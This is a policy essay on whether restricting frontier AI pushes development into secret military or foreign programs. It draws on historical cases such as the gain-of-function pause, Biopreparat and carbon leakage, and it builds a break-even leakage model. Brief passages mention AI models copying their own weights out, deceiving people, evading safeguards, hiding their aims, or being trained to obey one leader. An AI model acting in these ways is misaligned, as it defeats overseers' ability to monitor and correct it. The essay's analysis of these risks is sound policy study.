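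Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that nobody needs to intend this outcome. Officials and companies make hurried decisions for ordinary reasons and often partly reverse them, but each round leaves information a little more restricted and power a little more concentrated.

The gravest fear is a coup. Leaders who want to seize power illegally usually need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials would weaken this protection. In a classified program, very few people might be able to notice that somebody had trained a model to obey one leader regardless of the law. Company executives could attempt the same thing, and a company has no inspector general. But they don't command an army, and the government could arrest them. A secret program run by the executive branch is more worrying in this respect because the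 people who would normally stop a coup might be planning it.

The evidence that alignment work would be worse is weaker. Bostrom wrote only that it would "perhaps" be less competent. The best evidence is a January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". This suggests that a military program may not be more patient than a company. But the memo was about how quickly the Pentagon should adopt AI, and private developers are also racing each other.

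### Why it could be safer

The best argument for military custody is protection against theft. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, American safety rules won't affect how it uses them. Armed forces can vet staff for links to foreign intelligence, keep computers off the internet and put guards around buildings. Companies do some of this, but they also have to hire quickly and serve millions of customers.

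NSPM-11 partly supports this argument. It directs the NSA and other agencies to help willing companies protect their models, with threat intelligence, personnel vetting and joint research that companies "cannot undertake alone". But if companies can get this help while remaining private, the risk of theft is a stronger reason to cooperate with the state than to move the work into a secret program.

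The government's security record is also mixed. In 2015 it discovered that hackers had stolen the background-check files of more than 20 million people, and starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA.

A military program also has the advantage of clear command. An officer ordered to shut a system down must obey, and the program has no product to launch or investors to satisfy. In a company, someone who wants to delay a model may have to persuade colleagues who own shares whose value depends on its release. But clear command helps only if the people at the top want caution. A president who believed that a rival was about to overtake the United States could just as easily order the program to continue.

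The Pentagon has also long had an operational test office, independent of the people who buy weapons, that checks whether those weapons work in realistic conditions. But the latest Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Past military programs have included both the navy's carefully run reactors and badly polluted nuclear weapons plants, so military control does not guarantee discipline.

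### The strike on the school in Minab

A strike in the 2026 American and Israeli war on Iran gives a small test of how the Pentagon accounts for failures involving AI. The strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The armed forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, in the war. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By November 26, nearly nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

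Congressional committees may know more than the public does, so the delay doesn't prove that nobody has held anyone to account. But outsiders cannot tell how much the AI contributed, and companies that make similar systems cannot learn from the mistake. California would not have published an individual incident report either, but the families of people killed by a company's product can usually sue and demand its documents, while American law bars most suits over combat. The strike also involved soldiers using a system, so it is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would handle an accident while training a model.

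### Bills to regulate military AI

Members of Congress introduced several bills in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would turn versions of Anthropic's contract terms into law, limiting autonomous killing and the surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The bill would restrict the military's use of models but not their development.

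Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act is much more detailed. It would hold a named commander accountable for every use of an AI weapon, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. Three senior officials would have to jointly approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The operational test office would keep a central record of failures, and Congress would receive reports twice a year.

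But most of the HALO Act's requirements would not apply to cyber capabilities or to anything that is not a weapon system. Both exceptions matter for frontier models, whose hacking abilities prompted the June restrictions. Its whistleblower section is broader and would cover anyone who develops AI for military or intelligence purposes.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, would do the most to address displaced development. It would cover companies that develop or provide frontier models under a Defense Department contract, including contracts for training. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights or a model's attempt to copy its own weights out, and seven days to report other worrying behaviour, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or an ability to automate research towards more powerful AI. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services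 committees.

On paper, these deadlines are tighter than SB 53's 15 days, and the list of things to report is wider in some respects. But the reports would stay inside the government, and the defence secretary would decide which models count as frontier models. The bill would also require an official of at least under-secretary rank to approve high-risk uses, such as support for lethal targeting, and the Pentagon would normally have to tell Congress 15 days before the first deployment. The Pentagon could still train a dangerous model under these requirements, but it would struggle to hide a serious incident from every legislator.

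The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 has a better chance of becoming law than any of these bills, because Congress passes a defence act every year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft by 18 votes to 9, according to Small Wars Journal. The draft would write the requirement for human judgment into law. It would also require the Pentagon to build its weapons so that operators can supervise them and shut them down, and to record failures and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but still let it help choose targets, which Gillibrand's bill would restrict.

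The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. A House amendment would extend that policy to AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Basumallik and colleagues compared the two versions in July, when both were still drafts, and warned that the final provisions could be very different.

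### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

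Even allies will find it difficult to agree on wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control". A treaty that settled the wording would put some limits on how a military program could use a frontier model, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect the program while it was training one unless governments agreed to rules that go well beyond weapons.

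## What happened when other technologies were restricted?

Restrictions on other technologies have pushed some work elsewhere, but seldom most of it. In two well-known examples, the work had begun before the restriction. Economists have carefully measured the leakage share only for environmental rules. Their model estimates range from slightly below zero to 130 percent, and studies of what companies did afterwards mostly find less leakage. There are histories, audits and product counts for a pause on risky virus research, the Soviet germ-weapons program, American nuclear weapons plants and the export limits on encryption, but nobody seems to have calculated a leakage share for any of them.

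The useful questions in each case are what the rule restricted, what moved, how much of it moved, and whether outsiders then saw less of the work.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments alter a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily or makes its host sicker. Scientists use them to learn which mutations to watch for, but critics fear that an altered virus could escape. On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses when scientists could reasonably expect them to make the virus more dangerous to mammals.

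The National Institutes of Health's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, a notice to the scientists it supports, withheld new and continuing grants but only encouraged researchers who already had funding to stop. A company or private foundation could have kept paying for the same experiments. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* that most American rules on this research still applied only to federally funded work nine years later.

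The US moratorium on funding high-risk virus research affected 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Ten received exemptions over the next three years. When the moratorium ended in December 2017, NIH's director, Francis Collins, called the other eleven "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

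Where work did stop, at least some of the scientists stayed where they were and did other research. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the health department's official record, describes two avian flu projects whose money went to permitted research under the same grants. Both projects got approval to resume in 2019. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin, was better placed than most to continue abroad because he also ran a laboratory in Tokyo. Yet when the pause ended, his team planned to propose experiments it had been unable to do during it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

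The pause also stopped work it was not aimed at. Officials suspended all of Andrew Pekosz's laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to make a new virus, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Another virologist, Seema Lakdawala, cut back her work on dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015. Research that people abandon has not moved elsewhere, so it does not count as displaced.

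Nobody appears to have data on whether laboratories abroad took over the work. An American scientist whose proposal later failed a government review asked in Undark who would do it if US-funded teams didn't, and what rules they would follow. Schuerger and colleagues found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 whose experiments strengthened or weakened a pathogen. American institutions contributed to 53 percent of them and Chinese institutions to 21 percent. But most of this is fairly ordinary disease research, and the count does not compare the years before and after the pause. The riskiest experiments are a tiny part of it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who advised the government on them, thinks perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do them. If he is right, one laboratory's decision could change the leakage share a lot without showing up in a survey of publications.

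The most common example is the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which received American money through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. The money came from an NIH grant that paid for experiments mixing parts of different bat coronaviruses, according to UNMC's *NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago*. In 2016 NIH staff flagged some of the proposed experiments for review, and the agency decided that the pause did not cover them, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know that used released records. Scientists still disagree about whether the Wuhan experiments counted as gain-of-function research and whether a laboratory accident started the COVID-19 pandemic.

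Neither dispute has much bearing on whether the pause pushed research abroad. The grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause, and nobody has shown that an experiment went to Wuhan because an American laboratory could not do it.

The case is better evidence about oversight. An audit by HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that the Wuhan institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak. EcoHealth could not get the scientific records it wanted. American officials lost sight of research they had funded, which supports the displacement claim's point about visibility.

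Domestic oversight grew a little. The health department replaced the pause with a review of the riskiest proposals before it funded them. By 2024 the reviewers had considered four projects, approved two, and rejected the riskiest parts of the others. The Congressional Research Service (2022) noted that no other agency appeared to have such a process.

A new American policy may provide a stricter test. From mid-November 2026, it is due to end federal support for research that the government classes as gain-of-function and add oversight of some international collaborations, according to Infection Control Today (2026). It is too recent to have had measurable effects.

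### Biopreparat and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans governments from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it that April and broke it for about twenty years. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a pharmaceutical organisation that was civilian in name only. Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir *Biohazard*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover. The whole program employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*.

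The dates don't support the displacement claim, although this account of a ban followed by a huge secret program under a false label appears to fit it almost perfectly.

The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since about 1928 (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Sometime between 1969 and 1971, before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders decided to expand the program greatly. A top-secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat.

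Zilinskas finds other motives. The old program had stagnated, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science lagged badly. Ovchinnikov reportedly remarked that the Communist Party would pay nothing for ten medicines but would give full support to one weapon. Generals feared American technology and the prospect of fighting a country as populous as China. Officials also distrusted President Nixon's November 1969 decision to end the American germ-weapons program, and security officers told Soviet scientists that the Americans were continuing it.

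This reconstruction has weak points because the Soviet decision papers are still secret and most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat scientists who were not senior enough to hear why the leadership made its choice. But the treaty could have caused the expansion only if Soviet leaders were reacting to a ban they had not yet signed.

The treaty probably did affect how the Soviets hid the program. Zilinskas writes that it was kept more secret than even nuclear weapons because international law was about to forbid it. Soviet industry already made drugs and proteins by growing microbes, so a civilian front was easy to build. The military work therefore spread into civilian institutes, the opposite of the shift Bostrom fears for AI. This was not entirely new, since a civilian health agency had helped with military germ research in 1928.

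Outsiders saw very little of the Soviet biological weapons program, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes Western intelligence on the program in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The first defector from the program reached the West in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had violated the convention. It is harder to say that oversight fell after the convention, because neither the Soviet public nor foreign governments had been able to inspect the earlier program.

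The United States did give up its offensive program, and there is no sign that its weapons scientists took the work to another country. Their laboratories became a cancer research centre. A Soviet delegation toured the site in August 1972, before the conversion had really started, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

### Nuclear weapons plants and the navy's reactors

No American nuclear weapons work moved to escape civilian licensing, because the government was making bombs before the licences existed. The comparison here is between programs under the same exemption, and it is relevant only to oversight.

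Since 1954 a company has needed a federal licence to run a nuclear power plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued these licences since 1975. The Energy Department and its predecessors set their own safety rules for the weapons plants, which private contractors ran for them. Secrecy kept most outsiders away for decades.

US nuclear weapons plants had poor safety and environmental records. Rocky Flats, near Denver, where workers made the plutonium cores of bombs, had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant in 1989, and the contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government still stores about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, more than a third of which have probably leaked. Cleaning up the whole weapons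 complex will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Outside oversight of US nuclear weapons plants came late, although it did not require the government to publish bomb designs. The Energy Department argued that the federal hazardous waste law did not cover its weapons plants until a court in Tennessee ruled against it in 1984. Congress set up an independent safety board in 1988, which can make recommendations but cannot license or close a plant. In 1992 Congress let states fine federal facilities that broke the waste law.

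The navy's reactors have the same exemption from licensing but a very different reputation. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the program in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The navy reports that its ships have travelled more than 160 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident. One office controls reactor design, crew training, operation and disposal. Its director normally serves for eight years and answers to both the navy and the Energy Department. The office has asked civilian regulators to review new designs, although it does not need their permission.

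This record rests mostly on the navy's own reporting. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably because a pipe failed and the reactor shut down, leaving too little power to surface. The army also ran reactors without licences, and an accident at one of them killed three operators in Idaho in 1961. Licensing doesn't guarantee safety either, since the Three Mile Island plant that partly melted down in 1979 had a licence.

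Several things could plausibly explain why the navy did so much better than the weapons plants. Submarine crews live beside the reactor, and foreign ports would turn away ships they thought were unsafe. The weapons plants had production targets, and the people who drank the water downstream had no say in running the plants. Rickover's strictness and long tenure surely helped the navy too. With so few programs to compare, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

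### Export limits on encryption

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and the versions they could easily export mostly had 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in roughly eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. The American versions of the same products used 128-bit keys, which nobody could break by guessing.

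Some development moved abroad. In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian business to sell full-strength encryption products worldwide, and hired two Australians who had written a popular free encryption library. The makers of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers in Norway scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

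Foreign companies also sold more encryption products. In 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

Industry used counts of foreign encryption products as evidence that US export limits were sending business abroad, but the counts don't show how much business moved. The internet was spreading quickly, and foreign programmers would have written encryption software even if Americans had been free to export theirs. A count also gives a tiny Swiss product the same weight as Microsoft's browser. The most popular browsers and operating systems remained American throughout, and most foreigners used the weakened versions. So for several years the limits achieved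 some of what the intelligence agencies wanted. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old weak keys, which attackers could exploit.

American officials had no licensing power over encryption written and sold abroad, but the CIA secretly owned a foreign supplier, at first jointly with West German intelligence. The Swiss company, Crypto AG, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments.

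### How much pollution moves

Economists have studied displacement most closely in climate policy, where they call it carbon leakage. An emissions trading system limits the carbon that companies may emit and requires them to hold a permit for each tonne. This makes production more expensive inside the system, so a steelmaker may lose sales to foreign rivals or build its next plant elsewhere. The leakage rate is the leakage share counted in tonnes of carbon.

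Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies from around the world. In 25 modelling studies, which simulate what companies will do, leakage rates range from −8.25 percent to 90 percent, with a mean of 27.27 percent. A negative rate means emissions also fell outside the system, for example because companies there adopted the cleaner technology it encouraged. Chen and colleagues warn against applying the mean to any particular scheme.

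Earlier surveys vary almost as much. European Parliament (2020) put the average model estimate at about 15 percent. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, cites one range of 6 to 17 percent and another of 25 to 130 percent. A leakage rate above 100 percent would mean that the rule raised total emissions, which the IPCC thought unlikely in practice.

The models' results are more consistent on what lowers leakage. Each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions covered by a scheme lowers the estimated leakage rate by almost 5 points. In one model, leakage from lost competitiveness would drop from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's effort. Measures against leakage, such as a carbon charge on imports, lower the estimated rate by about 9 points.

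Studies of what companies actually did give a different picture. Chen and colleagues pooled the results for each way in which emissions might move:

| Possible route | Pooled effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity from neighbouring states | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions transferred within a company | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
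| Investment outside the scheme | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The studies used different units, so the rows cannot be compared by size, and none of the figures is a leakage rate. If an interval includes zero, chance could explain the result. Only investment clearly moved, though coal plants just outside the regulated American states also generated slightly more electricity.

In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (2021), Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues used data from 2007 to 2014 on where multinationals emitted carbon to test whether companies had shifted emissions out of the EU's emissions trading system, the most direct kind of displacement. They found no significant evidence of it. In China, however, some companies in the regional pilot schemes did transfer emissions to sister companies that the schemes did not cover.

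The effects were small partly because the rules were mild. Most of the trade studies cover the early phases of the European system, when the industries most exposed to foreign competition received generous free permits. Low leakage under rules that cost companies little is weak evidence about leakage under strict ones. Model estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how readily customers switch suppliers. Many models also assume that capital cannot move, so they leave out the investment effects that the observational studies found.

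Price does not fully explain it either. Investment left the Chinese pilot schemes within about three years, even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne. Climate policy as a whole may also move more activity elsewhere than permits alone do. After the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, countries with emission targets imported about 5 percent more goods, and the carbon intensity of their imports rose by about 8 percent, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Caron (2022) concludes that researchers have not settled the likely size of carbon leakage, though the chapter's subtitle is "Some, but not too much, probably".

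Other pollution rules have moved production too. Rema Hanna estimated in 2010 that the American Clean Air Act led the multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign output by about 9 percent. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, it exported more old car batteries for recycling in Mexico, where regulation was weaker. Shinsuke Tanaka and colleagues found that more babies were then born underweight near the Mexican recycling plants.

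### How far the cases carry over to frontier AI

Virus research, like frontier AI, has a small expert workforce. About a dozen laboratories do the riskiest experiments, and only five to ten companies matter for frontier models. But the American pause worked by withholding federal money, whereas frontier developers rely on private capital. Virus experiments are also far easier to restart elsewhere than frontier training runs, which need a huge stock of scarce chips. About a fifth of the papers that Schuerger and colleagues found used serial passage, which means infecting one animal or dish of cells after another until the pathogen changes. This needs only basic laboratory equipment. Researchers also had a reason to wait out the pause, because the government had promised a new policy at the end of it. A company with investors and competitors might be less patient.

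Biopreparat is mainly relevant to governments that would sign an agreement and cheat. A fermenter can make a medicine or a weapon, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Biopreparat had more than 25,000 workers and stayed hidden for well over a decade, so a large workforce need not expose a project in a closed country. The need for chips might. The Soviet Union could grow its own microbes, but almost any government that wanted a secret frontier model would have to get its hardware from a few foreign suppliers or divert it from its own companies.

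Nuclear weapons plants are physically the closest match to frontier AI development, with large sites, scarce materials and specialists whom few other employers could use. They offer no evidence on whether civilian rules would push AI into the military, because the work was never civilian. The navy's reactor program under Rickover offers only a limited lesson on oversight, because its engineers knew what a reactor accident was and could measure radiation. AI researchers have no equally reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims, so a military AI program that copied the navy's discipline might still miss the problem.

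Encryption controls are a poor precedent for limits on AI training. A few programmers with ordinary computers could write strong encryption software from published mathematics, and no government could stop them by controlling hardware. Large training runs need many advanced chips, which regulators can target. The precedent is closer for rules on releasing models, because a finished model is a file, and once someone has posted its weights, copying them abroad is as easy as copying the encryption program PGP was.

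Environmental studies have the best numbers, but the rules they measure are the least like a ban. A company can stay where it is and pay a carbon price, but it could not pay to continue under a moratorium, so leakage might be higher than in any of these studies. It might also be lower, because a steelmaker can buy a furnace in many countries, while a frontier developer would have trouble getting enough chips in most of them. The finding on investment probably applies best to AI. Existing factories tend to stay, and companies respond to a rule when they decide where to build next. AI companies make that decision often because their chips go out of date within a few years.

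## When would displacement outweigh the safety a rule brings?

Displacement outweighs the safety a rule brings when it adds more risk to the work that moves than the rule removes elsewhere. A simple mathematical model shows how much work would have to move for that to happen. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

### The break-even leakage share

Let A be the amount of frontier work without the rule, and r the risk per unit of that work. A unit might be one percent of all the computing power used for frontier training. Total risk is then Ar.

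The rule pushes an amount M out of the regulated sector and changes the risk of each remaining unit from r to r′. Some of that work simply stops, and the rest, the leakage share s, carries risk q per unit where it lands. Total risk falls if the work that stays and the work that reappears add up to less than before:

(A − M)r′ + sMq < Ar

Solving for s gives the break-even leakage share:

s* = [Ar − (A − M)r′] / (Mq)

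If the actual share is below s*, the rule makes the world safer. Above s*, it does harm.

If A = 100, r = 1 and q = 3, total risk starts at 100 and displaced work is three times as dangerous as work today. Suppose a moderate rule pushes out 20 units and makes the rest 30 percent safer (M = 20, r′ = 0.7). The 80 units that stay carry a risk of 56, so displaced work can add 44 before the total returns to 100. The 20 displaced units would add 60 if they all reappeared. The rule therefore lowers total risk if fewer than 44/60 of them, or about 73 percent, reappear.

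A complete ban displaces all 100 units of work. The resulting risk is zero if none of that work reappears elsewhere and 300 if all of it does. The ban reduces risk only if the leakage share, the fraction that reappears, is below one third. If displaced work is five times as dangerous (q = 5), the break-even leakage share falls to 44 percent for the moderate rule and 20 percent for the ban.

### Why stricter rules are more sensitive to leakage

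The same formula can be written another way:

s* = r/q + [(A − M)/M] × [(r − r′)/q]

For a ban, the break-even share is r/q, because no legal work remains to be made safer and only the work that stops can offset the leakage. When q is three times r, one unit that reappears cancels the benefit of stopping three. For other rules, the formula adds the safety gain on work that stays. Under the moderate rule, four units stay for every one that leaves, and their safety gain raises the break-even share from 33 percent to 73 percent.

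A ban can still be the better policy. If both rules had the same leakage share and q were 3, the ban would leave less total risk than the moderate rule as long as that share was below about 23 percent. Between 23 and 33 percent, the ban would be better than no rule but worse than the moderate rule. In practice, a ban would probably have a higher leakage share because it gives developers no legal way to continue.

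Some rules displace too little work to raise total risk. If a rule makes the remaining work 30 percent safer and pushes out fewer than about 13 of every 100 units of work, total risk falls even if all the displaced work resumes elsewhere at triple the danger. If the rule makes the remaining work only 5 percent safer, the limit drops to about 2.4 units. A disclosure law may bring only a small safety gain, but it also gives companies little reason to leave.

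*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models developers and the companies that build on their work, and finds that weak rules can also reduce safety when they apply to only part of that chain. In that case, r′ would be higher than r. If the moderate rule made the remaining work 10 percent riskier, its break-even share would be 20 percent, worse than the ban's.

### How much of the world's work the rule covers

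A country's size does not change the break-even share for a ban, but it does limit the possible benefit. A country with 3 of the 100 units can remove at most 3 percent of the risk, even with no leakage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that overly strict and broad rules in Britain might deny people AI's benefits without reducing global risk much.

A rule that binds only one company has a similar problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) simulates three laboratories racing for a commercial prize. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. It falls to 57 percent if one laboratory cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, and to 6 percent if a rule makes all three do so. When only one is restrained, the other two also cut their research, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power,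 the opposite of leakage. This response depends on the size of the prize, and under other assumptions rivals respond to a small cut by speeding up.

Wider coverage also leaves fewer places for work to move to. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

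### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the break-even shares change from the q = 3 case when one assumption changes at a time. "Over 100%" means the rule helps even if all the work reappears.

| Assumption | Moderate rule | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 73% | 33% |
| Displaced projects are half their old size (share counted in projects) | Over 100% | 67% |
| A secret race raises q to 6 | 37% | 17% |
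| Better security lowers q to 2 | Over 100% | 50% |
| Each unit that stops brings an extra benefit of 0.3, because delay is useful | 76% | 39% |
| Each unit that stops brings a cost of 0.3, because delay is harmful | 70% | 26% |

A project that loses its chips and investors may restart at a fraction of its size, so counting displaced projects can overstate leakage. It may also have less to copy from other laboratories. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates two rival countries, in which the follower gets about 81 percent of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's advances. When the leader halts, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up. A hidden laboratory would face the same difficulty if the legal laboratories it learned from had stopped. But slow work can still become dangerous eventually, so some of the safety benefit is only delay.

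Displaced work is more likely to be hidden, and hidden rivals are harder to trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at its own pace. When a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), earlier race models mostly show that openness about capabilities reduces risk, except in very intense races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

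A displaced program would also usually start from behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who fell behind took more unsafe options. This is a reason to expect a higher q, though a game is weak evidence about how a ministry or a laboratory would behave.

If a military site protects a model against theft better than a company did, this lowers q, the danger of displaced work relative to today's work. If q falls to 1, a ban cannot increase total risk unless more work appears outside the rule than it stopped. Better security also slows competitors. In Gan's two-country simulation, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The leader can then pause for longer, and the chance of catastrophe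 falls from 29 to 18 percent.

A ban can stop most projects and still raise total risk if one that continues is dangerous enough. Suppose ten equal projects carry a total risk of 100 and a ban stops nine of them. If the remaining project is three times as dangerous as a normal one (q = 3), total risk falls to 30. But if it is the most reckless of the ten and is twelve times as dangerous as a normal project, total risk rises to 120, even though the leakage share is only 10 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome of AI development in general. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Those programs existed without any ban, though, so only the danger a ban adds to them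 counts against it.

Adding up risks also works only when they are small. If five independent projects each have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 83 percent, not the 150 percent that adding gives. If the risk without a rule is already that high, displacement can raise it less.

Delay helps if researchers use the time to make later models safer, which would lower both r and q. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) simulates a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, even when safety research is only about as productive as the plan requires. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

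Delay can also be harmful. Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker. Bostrom counts the deaths that would occur during a delay, before advanced AI might provide better medicine. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes. In his models the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, or very slow, because waiting adds little safety.

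### When a rival is already racing

The small model leaves out work that was never under the rule, such as a foreign program that continues at full speed. Gan's two-country simulation includes such a program. The simulation's main assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the last stretch of development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

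In that simulation, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, but with a rival racing, it raises the world's chance of one from 80 percent to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader late in development, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up with equally powerful models and less safety research. Other rules do better. Requiring the leader to shift computing power from customers to safety research, until safety gets 25 percent of the total, lowers the world's chance from 80 percent to 57 percent because it does not slow the leader down.

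A rule could therefore increase risk without displacing any work, even with a leakage share of zero. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends once either country finishes. If both programs continue to the end, the chance is 99 percent with or without the cap.

### The low and high cases

The case for expecting little harm from displacement relies mostly on a low s. *Mitigating pause failures*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, argues that governments could track chip sales and keep chips from uncooperative states. PauseAI thinks secret private groups could not gather enough resources until at least a decade after the big companies could. But it accepts that it would probably be bad if an uncooperative actor got there first, so it seems to share Belrose's view that q is high. It disagrees with Belrose mainly over how much work would move.

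If PauseAI is right and s is 10 percent, with q = 3, a ban would lower total risk from 100 to 30, and the moderate rule would lower it to 62. In a high case, with s at 50 percent and q = 5, the ban would raise total risk to 250, and even the moderate rule would raise it slightly, to 106. Belrose gave no numbers, so the high case is only one reading of that argument.

The evidence suggests a different leakage share for each route. The share is probably low for relocation from the United States, since the government can block chips, money and model weights. It could be much higher for a smaller country. Results from climate policy vary just as widely. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) found no evidence that climate laws had increased leakage over two decades, while *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimated a rate of about 70 percent for a Danish carbon tax.

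British copyright law may cause high leakage but little harm. Much of the training that Britain misses out on probably happens in the United States, where the same companies face about the same safety rules as before. If so, q is close to r, and Britain's loss is mainly economic.

In the United States, a high share would most plausibly come from military exemptions, because a company would only have to change its customer. However, defence contracts are still far too small to replace commercial revenue. The value of q is also uncertain on this route, since secrecy would raise it and better security might lower it. A new state laboratory would probably have a low share for its first few years, while it looked for researchers and chips.

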